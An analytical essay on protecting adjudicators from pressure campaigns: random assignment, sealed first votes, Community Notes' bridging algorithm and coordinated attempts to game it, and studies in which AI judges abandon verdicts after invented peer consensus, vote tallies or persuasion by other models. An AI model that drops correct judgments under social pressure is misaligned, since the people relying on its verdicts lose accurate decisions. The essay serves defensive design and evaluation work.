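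Random assignment stops a party from choosing a sympathetic or easily frightened judge. If the court also announces the judge's name late, a campaign has less time to find and lobby that judge. The organizers of the ICLR conference used similar reasoning when they gave every paper a new area chair after the reviewer leak. Most of the support for random assignment as a defense against campaigns is reasoning of this kind.

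Secure tenure has better evidence behind it. Washington's judges became harsher as elections approached, unless they were about to retire. Pennsylvania's ten-year terms show that a long term is not enough if the judge must win another vote to stay. A single nonrenewable term would remove the re-election incentive, but also the voters' main way to replace a bad judge.

Anonymity protects adjudicators from threats, favours and retaliation. The most relevant evidence comes from Community Notes, a program in which users of X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Borwankar and colleagues on a change that hid contributors' identities. Contributors then wrote more often, and their writing became better and more neutral. This is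 encouraging, but it concerns note writers rather than judges under threat. Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a conflict of interest, so someone trustworthy still has to know who the adjudicators are.

### Sealed first verdicts

All these rules can fail if panel members influence one another before forming their own views. Suppose nine judges each have a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and their errors are independent. If they vote in sealed envelopes, the majority is right 90% of the time.

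Now suppose they vote aloud, one after another, and each judge sensibly combines the earlier votes with a private reading of the evidence. If the earlier votes and the private reading balance, the judge follows the private reading. Once one side leads by two votes, a single contrary reading can't outweigh the lead, so every later judge follows it. Economists call this an information cascade, and it means that a campaign that sways the first two judges could win all nine votes. The majority is now right only 84% of the time. In 58% of cases the vote is unanimous but reflects only the first two judges' readings of the evidence, whereas sealed votes would be unanimous about 4% of the time.

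Real people do not follow this model exactly, but experiments support the concern about letting people see each other's opinions. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate facts, such as the number of murders there, five times each. Some saw other participants' answers between rounds. These students' estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

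Simon Farrell replied that the same data showed a benefit, because individual participants' estimates improved. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that discussion could also improve the group average if everyone had similar influence. When one person was much better connected than the rest, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Together, the experiments support having people share their views after recording them, but not giving early or prominent views extra influence.

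Vote tallies can have a similar effect. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news website one artificial positive vote. Those comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average than comments left alone. The researchers also gave some comments an artificial negative vote, but other users corrected those. A single vote is a far weaker signal than several hundred complaints, though users who rate comments for fun may take less care than a moderator does.

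A panel could apply these findings in two stages. Each member first reads the record alone and submits a verdict with reasons. The members then read one another's reasons, and anyone who changes their vote has to name the fact or argument that prompted it. The panel keeps both sets of votes, so a reviewer can see whether the discussion corrected a few mistakes or moved everyone at once. This design keeps the benefit Farrell found, but the experiments above did not test it on contested legal or moderation cases.

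Hu and Qu's AI panel offers a more direct comparison. It wrongly flagged far fewer harmless items when each model judged alone than after reading a shared message from invented peers. Giving each model a separate context would keep one model's message from reaching the rest. It would not help if the misleading claim were in the disputed item itself, such as a comment thread full of accusations, because every model would still read it.

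### How Community Notes counts support

Panels usually count each vote equally. Community Notes instead looks for notes that people who normally disagree both find helpful, an approach called bridging. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the method, which both X and Meta use. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the system models it as

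predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh, and i_n is the note's own effect. The last term is the viewpoint match, which is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The system estimates all these numbers together from people's rating histories, without asking anyone about their politics. The main line of disagreement it finds usually corresponds to political orientation.

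X shows a note to the public only if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second condition, that the note's viewpoint number f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the note's own effect as a kind of average:

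i_n = Σ(r − μ − i_u − f_u × f_n) / (n + λ)

The sum runs over the note's n ratings, r is each actual rating, and λ pulls the result towards zero. The system subtracts the part of each rating that the baseline, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint match can explain, then averages what is left.

In this example, three notes are rated by people with viewpoints of +0.8 or −0.8 and no general tendency to be generous or harsh. μ is 0.17, and λ is 0.15n, so the average is divided by 1.15.

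| Note | Helpful ratings, + side | Helpful ratings, − side | Average rating | Average viewpoint match | Note's own effect | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | No raters | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.19 | No |
| B | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.27 | No |
| C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.46 | Yes |

Note A's own effect is (1.00 − 0.17 − 0.61)/1.15 = 0.19. The viewpoint match is large because the fitting procedure penalizes a large f_n less than a large i_n, so it attributes one-sided support mostly to viewpoint. If another 10,000 people from the same side rated note A helpful, its own effect would still be 0.19. Note C has weaker support overall, but viewpoint can't explain that support because both sides like the note equally.

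The method therefore removes most of the benefit of sending more supporters from one side. But it measures whether people on opposing sides accept a note, which is different from whether the note is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a good result for notes on one subject, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes the system failed to publish.

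### Attempts to manipulate the ratings

Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could sometimes make the core formula score a weak note as if both sides supported it. X's full system adds safeguards by looking for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side.

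X also responded to the finding with a form of random assignment. Anyone can still rate any note, but the system now recalculates each score using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note stays hidden. An organizer who tells supporters which notes to rate can't control which of them receive requests. If the system sent requests to a random 1% of contributors, an organizer would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample. That figure comes from the researchers' cost model, not from attacks on the live system. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company.

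Blocking a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one, because the bridging rule requires support from both sides and either can withhold it. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters marked down helpful notes with one slant, almost none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, as few as 5% could be enough.

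About 1.3 million people in X's data files have rated a note, and 5% of them would be 65,000. A real campaign might need far fewer, since most contributors seldom rate anything. The simulation also can't show how many real raters act in bad faith, or how well X would detect them.

At least some people try to sway Community Notes by organizing raters. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as unhelpful. The note, which corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, was already public. About 24 hours later, it lost its "helpful" status. Researchers found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, because notes attract more ratings of every kind once the public can see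 them.

A small group can also hold much of the influence without any campaign. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most polarized. When they reran the published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes (3%) lost their "helpful" status.

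Ten people out of 1.3 million could have a striking amount of influence, but the result doesn't show that they judged badly, because removing thousands of careful ratings would also leave some notes short of agreement. A fairer test would compare this result with the effect of removing the same number of ratings from people chosen at random.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, best match the notes' estimated quality. On 45 million real ratings, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that many more ratings would produce, because the researchers had no independent measure of truth. In simulated attacks, the method also substantially reduced the distortion of targeted notes' scores. However, a rater who is often right when most others are wrong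 could lose influence.

### Notes that arrive late or never

The drawback of requiring broad agreement is that many notes never get it. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes written up to January 2025 became public. The share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also reports a broad decline from May 2024. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one.

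Many unpublished notes are presumably wrong or unnecessary, so these figures are not error rates. Truong and colleagues' simulation gives a better idea of the errors, because the researchers set the true quality of each note. Even without bad raters, the algorithm typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The average rater in the realistic version had rated less than 1% of the notes, so a shortage of ratings is probably a large part of the problem, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

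Delay makes the published notes less useful. Estimates of the average wait range from 15 to 26 hours in studies cited by Mohammadi et al. and Truong et al. One of those studies found that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. Accurate notes are also less likely to appear on polarizing subjects, where campaigns are most likely.

AI has increased the supply of notes. X began letting AI systems propose them in September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day. Miller and colleagues, who run the program, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it avoids posts that are unlikely to receive a successful note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor.

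Raters' time remains the bottleneck. A note needs about ten ratings to become public, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. An AI writer that learns what raters will accept may also avoid accurate but divisive corrections, which would raise the success rate without helping on the hardest subjects.

A tribunal can't leave a claim for unpaid wages undecided indefinitely, the way Community Notes can leave a note. A valid claim also shouldn't depend on whether the claimant's opponents find it acceptable. Bridging is therefore better suited to choosing which public comments or corrections to highlight than to deciding someone's rights.

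### What an AI judge should see

An AI judge reads the evidence and any social cues in the same text, so the simplest protection is to remove the cues beforehand. Software could replace "312 people reported this post for harassment" with the two or three specific accusations in the reports, each linked to the passage it concerns. If the number of people is relevant, for example how many customers paid a wrongful charge, the software should supply a checked count and explain what it measures.

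Removing only the names would not be enough. When Hu and Qu rewrote their message from invented peers as a vote tally and tested it on three of the models with two sets of items, the false alarm rate still reached 100%. Instructions are also a weak substitute for removal. Telling one model to think independently restored fewer than half of the verdicts that the peers had changed. A reminder that it would be accountable restored 28%, and a general warning to be vigilant restored 19%.

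Names can show who has a stake in the outcome. Most models in Wang's audit experiment gave little weight to an unsupported opinion from the client's finance chief, which they could not have done without knowing the speaker's role. A better input would hide the name and rank but keep a verified label such as "party to the dispute" or "independent witness".

Only the intake office needs to know how many times a claimant has asked before. It should limit filings, because a claimant with unlimited independent hearings will eventually win one through a judge's error. The office can then send each permitted filing to a judge that starts with a blank conversation. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, a fresh start made Claude Sonnet 4.5 steadier but not GPT-5.1.

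Developers therefore have to test their chosen judges on the kinds of case and message those judges will face, because a general score can hide weaknesses on particular ones. In *Jagged Judges*, averaged across all types of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its two-way verdicts on whether political answers were evasive, but only 43% of those on whether a text was AI-written. The items most vulnerable to mild doubt often differed from those most vulnerable to a claimed consensus.

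How often a judge changes its verdict also depends on which model writes the challenge. As the persuader, Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70% of verdicts by copies of itself and 47% of those by other companies' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, at 19% and 36%. Claimants can use the same public models as a tribunal, so a test should include arguments written by a copy of the judge.

For a panel, Hu and Qu recommend measuring the errors of the combined vote and of each model under three conditions: alone, after a message with no opinion in it, and after a misleading message. They also suggest discounting votes that change sharply after the models see shared material, but they did not test this. A platform could also send cases to a person when the first, sealed votes are split, because such disagreement was the best predictor of unstable verdicts in *Jagged Judges*.

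### When to reopen a case

The surest way to stop a campaign from wearing down an AI judge is to refuse all further argument after the verdict. In *Jagged Judges*, this would have improved accuracy overall. For every 100 verdicts that the adaptive persuader changed in cases with a known right answer, refusing would have prevented 70 mistakes and 30 corrections. Under scripted pressure, 37% to 44% of the changes were corrections, so refusing would have prevented more corrections per 100 changes.

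Whether reconsideration helps depends on how accurate the judge already is. Let a be the share of challenged verdicts that are right, h the chance that reopening a case corrects a wrong verdict, and k the chance that it overturns a right one. Reopening improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)h > ak

If 60% of challenged verdicts are right, reopening must be more than 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one to correct more verdicts than it spoils. If 90% are right, it must be more than nine times as likely. A more accurate judge therefore needs a more selective test for reopening cases. These percentages cover only challenged verdicts, which may be right less often than the judge's verdicts overall if people with good grounds are more likely to complain.

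Requiring new evidence is one way to raise h relative to k. Before a case returns to a judge, someone checks that the filing contains a relevant document, fact or legal authority not already in the record. Repeated objections and claims about how many people disagree do not qualify. A fresh judge then reads the old record and the new material without seeing the first verdict. *Jagged Judges* did not test this rule, because its challenges used doubt, argument and claimed disagreement rather than new documents.

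The rule has two weaknesses. A campaign can forge a document, so the check has to cover authenticity as well as novelty. And some verdicts are wrong because the judge overlooked a page or misread a rule, which can be corrected without new evidence. Each party should therefore also get one review of the existing record by a different adjudicator, and should have to identify the passage the first judge missed or misread.
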